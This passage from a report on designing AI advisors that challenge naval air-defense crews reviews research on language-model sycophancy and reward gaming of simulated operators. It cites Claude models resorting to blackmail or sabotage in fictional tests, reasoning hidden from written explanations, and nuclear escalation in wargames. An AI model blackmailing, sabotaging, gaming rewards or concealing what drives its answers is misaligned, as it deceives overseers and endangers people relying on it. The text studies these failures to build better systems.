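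Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the methods that most reduce overreliance tend to frustrate people most, and that too much interruption can worsen performance.

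They also take time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* found that people under time pressure decided significantly faster when they saw the AI's answer at the start than when they had to answer first. For people who tended to rely too much on the AI, answering first took longer but improved accuracy on hard questions. The others showed a marginal trade-off of the same kind on easy questions. In the remaining cases, answering first took longer without improving accuracy.

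All these experiments tried to stop people from accepting a machine's answer too readily. A challenge has to make the crew question its own answer, and a method that works for the first purpose may not work for the second. A crew forced to commit to "hostile" before seeing the advisor's evidence might even defend that answer more stubbornly. A better precedent is a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Cohen and his co-authors cite. People became less overconfident when they had to look for reasons why they might be wrong. So the question the advisor asks probably matters more than the delay.

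An operator can press an "acknowledge" button without checking anything, and alert fatigue would soon make pressing it a reflex. A request to read back the altitude is harder to satisfy without looking at the display. On the Vincennes, the air warfare officer passed on reports of a descent while the correct altitude was on the console in front of him. Reading it aloud would have taken him two or three seconds and might have exposed the mistake to everyone on the circuit.

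A pause of a few seconds can be dangerous, because an anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 900 meters in three seconds. A pause that the crew doesn't understand can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. John Hawley says this happened to the Patriot batteries in 2003, when an order to bring standby launchers to ready made one fire by itself. A required check should therefore have a time limit that the crew knows, and the captain should be able to cancel it with one action. Compulsory pauses suit planned targets much better, for example when Maven flags an inconsistency in a database entry days before a strike.

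### Letting the machine's instruction take priority

Airline pilots already follow a machine's instructions in an emergency. Most airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their altitude and closing speed to estimate how soon one could collide with the airliner. It first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it tells them to climb or descend, usually less than 35 seconds before the possible collision. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

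On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying at the same altitude on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he didn't know TCAS had contradicted it. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

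German accident investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's crew had guidance that treated air traffic control as the main means of avoiding a collision, while other guidance told pilots not to maneuver against TCAS. Two Japanese airliners had already narrowly missed each other in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although TCAS had told them to climb.

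After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets air travel standards, stated explicitly that TCAS instructions take priority over a controller's. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once they report the instruction, the controller must stop directing their flight path until the conflict is over.

TCAS gave the right instructions in this accident, which is often cited as a reason to trust the machine. If both crews had followed them, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. But the collision also depended on there being two sources of instructions and no agreement about which took priority. A navy that gives its advisor the power to instruct would need to decide before the ship sails how those instructions rank against other orders, and everyone who might give the crew a conflicting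 order would need to know the rule.

Some fighter jets have systems that go further and take the controls from the pilot. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the American F-16 compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls up hard and hands back control. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had blacked out in a turn over Arizona. Its designers made it wait until almost the last moment, because pilots who fly low on purpose would have switched off a system that kept interfering.

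Both systems solve a geometric problem. TCAS can use the measured positions and speeds of two aircraft to calculate well whether they will pass too close. The ground is not disguised as something else. Each system also has a response that is nearly always safe. An unnecessary climb may disturb passengers or disrupt the traffic plan, and an unnecessary pull-up may spoil a training run, but neither is likely to kill anyone.

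An air defense advisor's sensors measure where a contact is and how it moves, but the crew must also infer who is flying it and what they intend. An enemy may be trying to mislead the crew. Holding fire is safe if the contact is an airliner but may be fatal if it is a missile.

A few narrow cases resemble collision avoidance. If a contact returns a valid encrypted reply that only friendly aircraft can send, a system could reasonably block a shot unless the captain deliberately overrides it. This block would not have saved Flight 655, which could not send such a reply, or the Tornado, whose transponder had probably lost power.

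### Who should have the last word

The case for giving the advisor more power is that it could save many lives. Suppose that a plain fact stops 40% of shots at harmless contacts and 10% of shots at attackers, while a binding order to hold fire stops all of both. Let each have an attention cost of 2. These figures are again invented. With 300 airline passengers and 40 sailors at stake, the average values are:

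| True chance that the contact is hostile | Value of the fact | Value of the order |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93 | 230 |
| 95% | 0.2 | −25 |

If the advisor correctly puts the chance that the contact is hostile at 20%, the order saves far more lives than the fact. If an enemy imitating an airliner deceives the advisor into estimating 20% when the true chance is 95%, the order causes 25 additional deaths on average, while the fact does almost no harm. Only a crew that is free to disagree can correct for the advisor's mistake. If the stakes are reversed, so that 300 sailors face a contact that might be a plane carrying 40 people, the order causes 30 additional deaths on average even at 20%, while the fact saves about 5 lives.

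A binding order would also separate power from responsibility. The standing American rules oblige a commander to defend the unit. If software blocked the shot and the ship sank, the designers and officials who set its limits years earlier would effectively have made the decision. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) argues that humans should be required to verify lethal actions. A machine that could only prevent shots would satisfy that rule, but he also wants human judgment to remain central in non-lethal decisions. His article is an opinion piece, and it doesn't explain what a captain should do when verification would take longer than the missile takes to arrive.

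The argument against leaving the final decision to commanders is that their judgment failed on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg. That is a good reason to give them better evidence, and perhaps to make them look at it, but a weaker reason to replace them, because an advisor using the Gettysburg's own IFF and data link would probably have agreed with the crew.

How crews respond to the advisor also matters more than its formal authority. The pathologists were free to ignore the AI, yet its estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimate. If a crew nearly always holds fire when the advisor recommends it, the recommendation is in practice an order, without the limits and testing that a navy would demand of an order. The Navy asks sailors to give forceful backup, but a captain can question a sailor about his reasons in a way that a crew with ten seconds left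 cannot question an advisor. A navy should therefore measure how often crews follow wrong challenges as well as right ones, and weaken the wording if they follow too many wrong ones.

Recording the challenges could shift this balance without any change in the rules. Investigators could use a log to see what the captain knew, and designers could use it to find the advisor's mistakes. But a log would also give the captain a personal reason to obey the advisor. Cohen and colleagues found that experienced officers already weigh possible damage to their careers when they decide how long to think. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues interviewed 25 American emergency medical workers for *From 911 to Hospital* (2026). The workers were concerned that AI would bring legal problems, loss of professional autonomy and extra friction. Their work differs from deciding whether to fire a missile, but a captain might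 reasonably share the first two concerns.

The danger is greatest if the log singles out ignored challenges. A captain who fires despite a challenge and hits an airliner would have a damning record against him, while one who obeys a false challenge and loses sailors could say that he followed the advice. Captains would learn to obey, so the log should also include challenges that crews followed, occasions when the advisor was silent, and what else was on the captain's screen. Investigators should judge whether the decision was reasonable given all of that, and not treat an ignored challenge as proof of fault, because the captain may have had a good reason to ignore it.

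On this evidence, the captain should still make the final decision. The advisor should normally give a fact, another explanation and a quick way to test that explanation. It might require a read-back when there is time and the evidence is strong. A block on firing is defensible only for a few conditions that the sensors can establish directly, and only with an override.

### A message for the Vincennes

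At 06:51, when the contact had been climbing for about four minutes and roughly three remained before the captain turned the firing key, the advisor could have displayed a shorter version of the message suggested earlier:

**CLIMBING since takeoff. Maybe Flight 655. Ask Sides.**

People read silently at about four words a second, so these eight words take about two seconds. That leaves one second to notice the message and find the contact. The altitude trend comes first because anyone can check it and it still helps if the reader stops there.

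The message should appear beside the contact's symbol on the screens of both the captain and the air warfare officer. Identifying the contact by track number would be risky, because crews confuse track numbers and this contact's number had changed three minutes earlier. A spoken message would have had to compete with other traffic on a busy voice circuit.

The crew would also need to have practiced what to do next. Hou and colleagues cite a simulation in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, while their communication and recall got worse. "Ask Sides" should therefore trigger a drill in which an assigned sailor makes the call, so nobody has to work out whose job it is.

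By 06:53:45, there would have been no time to hear back from the Sides. The advisor could then have cut the message to "CLIMBING, 11,400 feet" and asked the air warfare officer to read the altitude aloud.

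## Training an AI to disagree when the evidence warrants it

An advisor can send "CLIMBING since takeoff" only if its own assessment has not already shifted toward the crew's. The assessment of an advisor built on a language model might well shift, because such models tend to agree with their users even against the evidence, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. On the Vincennes, a sycophantic advisor might have repeated the "F-14" it read in the crew's reports, and the crew would have taken that as a second opinion.

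### Why a language model tends to agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is rewarded for answers that score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people prefer answers that accept their premises, the second model learns to score agreement higher, and training makes the language model agree more. People do seem to reward agreement. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites research in which users rated sycophantic models as better and trusted them more. In April 2025 OpenAI tuned an update of GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began encouraging bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but its tests had missed the problem, according to RLHF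 Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*.

Approval is probably not the main cause, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their later level. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One test resembles an advisor's work, because a user disputes a correct answer to a math or medical question. On that test, the models did worst before they had learned to follow instructions.

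A simpler cause is that the operator's opinion is part of the input. A language model bases its answer on everything it has been given, and "F-14 inbound" appears alongside the altitude readings. What people say about a situation is usually informative, so it makes sense for a model that learns from human writing to use it. A crew that believes it is under attack will sound very committed, and Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found across six models that answers shifted more when the user sounded more committed to a claim.

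### How often current models give way

The most relevant recent measurements come from medicine. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three models 308 multiple-choice questions about patients. When a model answered correctly, the researchers told it that one physician, a unanimous group of three physicians or a hospital review committee disagreed. In some runs they added that the current clinical guideline supported the model's answer. The table shows how often each model then switched to a wrong answer in runs where the researchers did not suggest a particular alternative.

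| Who disagreed | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three physicians | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Review committee | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |
| Any of these, but the guideline supports the model | 0% | 0.4% to 0.9% | 0% |

When the physicians named a specific wrong answer, GPT-4o deferred 1.4% of the time to one physician, 22.0% to three, and 24.1% to the committee. When the guideline supported its answer, it deferred at most 1.3% of the time.

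Some of these concessions may have been reasonable. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a physician disputes 20% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If three physicians independently dispute an answer, the chance that it is right falls to about 6%, so the model should change it. If two of them are only repeating the first, the chance is 50%, the same as if one physician had disputed it. The prompts did not say whether the physicians had judged independently, and the test used only cases in which the model was right. But an advisor would often hear several people repeating one person's mistake, as on the Vincennes, and would need to recognize when this was happening.

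The guideline result is less reassuring than it looks, because the models held firm after reading one unsupported sentence about a guideline they never saw. A sentence like "Intelligence confirms hostile" might be just as effective at making them give way.

GPT-4o changed its answers more in response to reasons than to rank. When someone named a wrong answer without arguing for it, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 1.2% of the time. When the message included a plausible but fabricated argument, the figure was 31.2%. Valid arguments corrected 93.5% of its wrong answers, so listening to reasons was mostly useful. An advisor would have an advantage over GPT-4o because it could check some of the operator's reasons, such as "He's descending", against the sensors.

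GPT-4o's stated confidence was little help in spotting its mistakes. In one high-risk condition, Zhu and colleagues described the physician as having been right in nine out of nine earlier cases. GPT-4o's average confidence was 91.5 out of 100 when its final answer was wrong and 92.0 when it was right.

### Pairs with the same data and opposite statements

One remedy is to show the model the same evidence with different opinions attached. A developer would write three versions of the input from one set of sensor data. The operator says "F-14 inbound" in the first, "That's the Dubai flight" in the second, and nothing in the third. The developer would then reward the model when its assessments of all three versions match.

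*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) did something similar with quiz questions. In its example, the user says "I like answer A", where A is 5, and then asks what 2+2 is. The researchers recorded the model's answer to the plain question, then trained it to give that answer when the user's preference was included. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also pairs a plain question with a version that includes the user's preference.

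The reward must depend on what the contact really was as well as on whether the model's answers match. If it depended only on matching, a model that called every contact 60% likely to be hostile would get a perfect score.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of this training on two small models. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of correct hints about as much. The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. The models had trained with the hint before the question, and when it came at the very end, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the wrong answers it caused. An operator may speak at any time, often after the advisor has received most of the data, so the training pairs should vary where the operator's statement appears.

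Ignoring correct hints matters less for an advisor than for a chatbot because the crew already has its own opinion. If the advisor mixes that opinion into its assessment, the crew will count it twice, much as the Patriot crews did when they took each other's reports as confirmation. However, the advisor should change its assessment when the operator reports a new observation, such as a lookout seeing an airliner's lights. Some training pairs should therefore differ by a real observation, and training should reward the model for giving two different answers.

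### Rewarding accurate probabilities

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how accurate a stated probability was. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated chance that the contact is hostile, and o is 1 if it was hostile and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. If the contact turns out to be an airliner:

- Advisor gave a 20% chance of hostile: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04
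- Advisor gave a 90% chance of hostile: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Over many contacts, a model scores best by reporting its honest estimate. If 20% of contacts of a certain kind are hostile, reporting 20% gives an average score of 0.16, where lower is better. Reporting 90% to match a worried crew gives 0.65, and reporting 0% to match a relaxed one gives 0.20.

Like overall reliability, the score can hide failures when attacks are rare. If 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, an advisor that always reports 0% misses every attack but still gets an average of 0.001. Developers should therefore score ambiguous contacts separately and check that the advisor beats one that always reports the base rate.

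### Rewarding what the crew does

A model can estimate probabilities accurately and still send its message too late or word it so that the crew ignores it. To train timing and wording as well, a developer can reward the model based on the outcome of the crew's decision. The simplest way is to run each scenario with and without the advisor's message and reward the advisor for any improvement in the outcome. If the crew would have held fire anyway, the advisor gets no reward and a small penalty for distracting them.

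This training takes far more runs than real crews could sit through, so most of the operators would have to be simulated, ideally from records of how crews behaved in exercises. The model could learn to manipulate them. If simulated crews always hold fire when they read "airliner", the model will get more reward for writing "airliner" than "climbing", even when the data show only a climb. Developers can limit this by checking each factual statement against the sensor data and giving no reward for a message that overstates the evidence.

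The model also needs a penalty for false challenges, or it will challenge too often. Suppose a justified challenge earns 1 point, a false one loses k points and silence earns nothing. The model then does better on average by challenging when the chance that the operator is wrong is above k ÷ (1 + k). That threshold is 80% when k = 4 and 20% when k = 0.25. Trainers should set k separately for each scenario, since the right threshold depends on how many people each error would kill and how many later challenges the crew will need to heed.

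The penalty should be based on what the contact actually was, not on the crew's opinion of the challenge. Otherwise, the developer would again be training the model to seek approval.

### Stubbornness and reflexive disagreement

Training against sycophancy can make a model less responsive to evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how four small models responded when a user disputed a correct answer without giving a reason, and when a note gave real evidence against a wrong answer. Before any special training, the models abandoned 17% to 74% of their correct answers under pressure and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones after reading the note.

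The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure. In one of the worst cases, a Llama model checking factual claims gave way 33 percentage points less often, but also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often. Training models both to resist pressure and to correct mistakes improved both skills on three of four question sets for the best models, but on only one of four for Qwen3-8B, which already resisted pressure well. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar trade-off in frontier models. Those that gave way less to users also tended to update less when they should have.

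A score that counts only how often a model gives way will make a stubborn model look good. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude train other models to do better on public benchmarks for problems including sycophancy. Such automated training could improve an advisor quickly, but with a one-sided score it would also quickly teach the advisor to be stubborn.

Two other findings suggest that the trade-off is not inevitable. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the trade-off is strongest when a model has to stop before it has finished reasoning. When models had enough room to reason, giving way and correcting mistakes became separate effects, and correction was the larger. An advisor has to keep its message to a few words, but its reasoning beforehand can be much longer and can start when the contact first appears. Bhalla and Gligorić asked models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested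 the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero without making the models ignore real evidence. Telling them not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired.

Models can also disagree with a person who is right. In the medical study, GPT-4o was 3.2 points less accurate, and Claude Sonnet 5 was 4.2 points less accurate, when a medical student offered the correct answer than when nobody offered an answer. An advisor with this tendency might discount a junior sailor's correct identification of an airliner, so the training pairs should vary the speaker's rank as well as the opinion.

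Badly chosen training cases could make this worse. The 2025 consistency training used pairs in which the user always preferred a wrong answer. A model trained only on such pairs could do well by rejecting whatever the user suggests. An advisor that learned to do this would challenge every threat expectation the operator stated, even the correct ones.

### Real cases and simulated ones

There are too few real cases to train on, and most of the famous ones involved no attacker. Of ten such cases, only the Stark and Pearl Harbor were real attacks. The other eight were Flight 655, the Gettysburg's Super Hornets, the Tornado and the Hornet of 2003, the Korean airliner, Petrov's alarm, and the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A model trained on these ten could learn that the contact is always harmless and be right 80% of the time. The sample is lopsided because shooting down an airliner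 leads to a public inquiry, while correctly shooting down a missile seldom does.

A language model has probably also read about these cases, so if a training scenario mentions Bandar Abbas and July 1988, the model can give the right answer from memory. Changing the names, places and numbers would help, but a few dozen altered cases would still be a poor training set.

Simulation can supply the missing cases. The developer first decides whether the contact is hostile, then generates its flight path, the sensor readings and any equipment faults. The crew's expectation is chosen separately, so that there are equal numbers of four kinds of case:

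| | Crew expects an attack | Crew expects no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Contact is an attacker | Stay silent: the crew has correctly identified a missile | Challenge: a jet turns toward the Stark |
| Contact is harmless | Challenge: Flight 655 climbs out of Bandar Abbas | Stay silent: the crew has recognized an airliner |

If the crew is right in half the training cases and half the contacts are attackers, the model can't do well by always assuming that the crew is wrong or that the contact is harmless. The attackers and harmless contacts also need to closely resemble each other. Some attackers should fly like airliners, and some friendly jets should have dead transponders, or the model will learn to rely on one easy sign.

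The source of the data can be a shortcut too. Navies have many recordings of harmless traffic but far fewer of attacks. If all the harmless contacts came from recordings and all the attackers from a simulator, the model could learn to recognize the simulator rather than the attack. Both groups should include recorded and simulated contacts.

Balanced training will make the model expect far too many attacks, but this is fairly easy to correct with Bayes' rule. Suppose half the training cases were attacks, and the model gives a contact a 90% chance of being hostile, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 100 contacts is hostile in practice, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or about an 8% chance. The correction works only if simulated attackers behave like real ones. Designers will have to guess at some of the real attackers' behavior, and an enemy may change it.

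### From ordinary conversation to a crisis

Most of this research used quiz questions and chat. A model that corrects a user's arithmetic might not contradict a captain under attack, and the nearest evidence on this concerns a different kind of misbehavior.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. They concluded that this happened mainly because nearly all the training examples of good behavior came from ordinary chat, and the lessons did not carry over to tasks in which the model used tools and acted on its own. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in such stories. A model trained mostly on accounts of tragic shootdowns might similarly treat an ambiguous contact as the start of another shootdown.

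They then compared remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar tests cut the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed good reasoning about why to behave that way, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well and did best in a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the rate was 19%.

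This suggests that an advisor's training cases should include the reason for each challenge. For example, a case that challenges the F-14 report could explain that the reply may come from the airfield, because the console is set to that range. This teaches the model to check where a signal came from, not just to challenge that one report, which could help with a fault that nobody simulated. Kutasov and colleagues also got a small improvement from adding tools and more varied instructions to chat exercises, even though the tools were no use for the task. A developer could similarly present anti-sycophancy exercises as track data and radio logs.

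Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference in more realistic tests. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about a model's intended values did change what it learned from later training. The two studies used different models and methods, so their results don't necessarily conflict. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the Anthropic team's view that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A navy should therefore not assume that a model that disagrees well in conversation will also do so in combat.

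Reading the advisor's written reasoning may not show what decided its answer either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An advisor could therefore give a sensible explanation based on the sensor data even though the captain's opinion had decided its answer. A more direct check is to change only the captain's statement and see whether the answer changes.

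Raising the stakes alone does not seem to make a model more careful. When Zhu and colleagues gave the physician a perfect record, GPT-4o abandoned 14% to 16% of its correct answers in high-risk cases and about 14% in low-risk ones. Persistence had more effect. When the researchers repeated "I disagree with your diagnosis. I believe you are wrong" for ten turns, GPT-4o changed 22.7% of its correct answers at least once, typically around the fifth turn. The information coordinator on the Vincennes was just as persistent. Training should include many examples of this kind of repetition, so that an advisor learns that the fifth report from the same person adds almost no evidence to the first.

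## Testing whether the challenges help

An advisor that has learned not to copy the captain's assessment may still speak too late, or so often that nobody listens. A navy can test for these problems in three ways, and an advisor can do well in one test and badly in another. The navy can test the model alone to see whether its assessment depends on what the operator says. It can run timed simulations to see whether crews decide better with the advisor. It can also follow crews through months of ordinary watches to see whether they keep listening to it.

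### The model alone

The tester gives the model one sensor record several times and changes only what the operator says about it. This resembles the paired cases used in training, but the records must be new to the model. A useful measure is framing sensitivity, the average stated chance of an attack when the operator expects one, minus the average when the operator expects a harmless flight. In this invented example, the model sees the same ambiguous track 20 times with each statement:

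| Operator's statement | Average stated chance that the contact is hostile |
|---|---|
| "F-14 inbound" | 52% |
| None | 35% |
| "That's the Dubai flight" | 27% |

The framing sensitivity is 25 percentage points. A negative figure would mean that the model's answers move away from whatever the operator says. Repetition matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of 20 answers each has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of 25 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

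Percentage points can understate important shifts. A rise from 1% to 6% is only five points, but it multiplies the odds of an attack by about six. The tester should therefore also count how often the operator's statement changes whether the advisor challenges a shot. If this advisor challenges a shot whenever it puts the chance of an attack below 45%, the statement "F-14 inbound" is enough to stop it from doing so.

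For every contact, one of the operator's two statements is right, and the tester should score the runs with the right statement separately from the runs with the wrong one. A model that copies the operator will look more accurate when the operator is right and less accurate when the operator is wrong, and averaging all the runs could hide this. A model that gets worse when the operator is right has learned to disagree by default.

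As in training, the operator should report a new observation in some runs, and the model's estimate should then move. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured how far models' probabilities moved after a sentence of evidence for or against a claim. In three model set-ups, the probabilities moved in the right direction by 19 to 25 points on average. In one of these set-ups, evidence stated as fact moved the probability only 2 points further than evidence presented as someone's report. An advisor like that would treat "The coordinator reports a descent" almost as if the radar had shown one.

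The results also depend on how the tester asks. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for the probability in a separate conversation that mentions no actions or payoffs, so that the stakes don't influence the estimate, and averages five answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's stated probability shows the direction of its belief but need not match its choices, so the tester should also record the message the advisor would send. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models gave different advice about risk when the same odds were presented as possible gains or possible losses. The effect was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%. Wording the same odds as "30% hostile" or "70% harmless" may therefore change the advisor's challenge.

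The closest published tests of this kind come from medicine. One is the study of 308 patient questions by Zhu and colleagues. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gives a model a clinician's argument and records whether the model keeps its diagnosis, adopts the clinician's or switches to a third. Switches to a third answer would be worth recording for an advisor too, because it might respond to pressure by changing its answer from "airliner" to "unknown".

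### Whether models lean toward escalation

A model's estimates can be biased toward threat even when the operator's opinion doesn't affect them. The tester can measure this bias in runs where the operator said nothing, by comparing the model's average stated chance of an attack with the share of contacts that were attackers. If 30% were attackers and the model's average was 45%, it overestimated the chance of an attack by 15 percentage points.

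Researchers have looked for something similar in wargames where language models run countries in a crisis. In each run of a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, one model played all eight imaginary nations, choosing from a list of 27 actions each day for two weeks. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

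More recent models have not clearly become more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. That is worrying for a system meant to advise people in a hurry, though the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. The deadline also limited the number of turns in the game, not the time the model had to think.

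*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) put policy questions to eight models about 380,000 times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but actual use in less than 2%. Some scenarios appeared with and without sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. These sentences significantly increased nuclear choices for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The test doesn't isolate the effect of a threat expectation, because the sentences also suggested a response.

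The models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem for an advisor. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A crew that consulted such a model once could not tell that it might answer differently if asked again.

Some of this is easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's wargame with one small model. An instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers to almost nothing cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if such a short instruction can change a model this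 much, a careless one might do comparable harm. An instruction to de-escalate could also have made an advisor on the Stark more inclined to treat the Iraqi jet as harmless.

None of these wargames shows how a model would interpret a radar track. The models mostly had to decide what a country should do, often with no correct answer, so a high rate of escalation isn't necessarily a high rate of error. Jensen and colleagues also found that a model's behavior in one area of nuclear policy often did not carry over to another. A navy should therefore measure which way its advisor leans on ambiguous contacts instead of inferring it from a wargame.

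### Crews with and without an advisor

A model that performs well alone does not necessarily improve the decisions of the people using it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients' care but took longer, and an air defense crew might not have the extra time.

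A simulation should compare crews that have no advisor, crews whose advisor only displays facts, and crews whose advisor also challenges them. Without the facts-only group, the tester could not tell whether the challenge helped or the altitude display alone would have done as well. Crews should be randomly assigned briefings that predict either an attack or a quiet watch, so that the tester knows what each crew expected before the contact. Some challenges must also be false. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), operators averaged 87% accuracy when an AI gave instant, correct cues, and 50% when the cues were deceptive.

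The tester then counts corrected decisions, which the crew got right but would have got wrong without the advisor, and spoiled decisions, which it got wrong but would have got right. A justified shot that comes too late counts as spoiled. Nobody can observe the same crew making the same decision both with and without a challenge. Just before the challenge appears, the tester can ask what the crew intends to do, but stating an intention may make the crew more stubborn. Comparing similar crews with and without challenges avoids this problem, but it shows only the net effect, so 12 corrected and 5 spoiled decisions would look the same as 7 corrected and none spoiled.

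The simulation should also record how many seconds each challenge adds to the crew's decision. The slowest cases matter more than the average, because an average delay of three seconds could include a few delays of fifteen.

The nearest published comparison is again medical. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians had limited time to decide whether each of 12 simulated injured patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked with no AI, with a simulated AI's summary of the patient's information, or with the summary and a recommendation that was occasionally wrong. Clinicians decided correctly more often with the summary and recommendation than with no AI, and took no longer. The summary alone did not help significantly. But the two kinds of AI support did not differ significantly from each other either, so the study doesn't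 establish that the recommendation helped. The recommendation also appeared whether or not the clinician was wrong, so it was not quite a challenge. The Navy's TADMUS trials had a more realistic setting but compared crews only with and without a new display.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) comes closer to counting corrected and spoiled decisions. When physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. A supporting citation raised their acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77% but cut their resistance to wrong advice from 92% to 35%. An advisor that names its source, as in "Airborne radar sees an aircraft here", might have the same effect on a crew. A simulation should therefore include false challenges with convincing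 sources.

### Twelve corrected and five spoiled

Suppose crews state their intended choices for 200 decisions, and an advisor challenges some of them before the crews decide. The advisor corrects 12 wrong choices, turns 5 correct choices into wrong ones, and leaves the other 183 unchanged. The crews make a net 7 more correct decisions, a gain of 3.5 percentage points.

This is encouraging but could be luck. If a change were equally likely to be a correction or a mistake, 17 changes would split at least this unevenly about 14% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.5 to 7.5 points. The tester would need about 520 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

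Those figures also hold only if the runs are independent. If ten crews did 20 runs each, one unusually obedient crew could account for many of the changes. Even with a correlation of 0.1 between runs by the same crew, the 200 runs would give only about as much information as 70 independent ones.

The totals also don't account for how many lives were at risk in each decision. If each of the 12 corrections saved a small plane carrying 40 people, and each of the 5 spoiled decisions led to 300 deaths on a ship, the advisor's challenges would have saved 480 people and led to 1,500 deaths.

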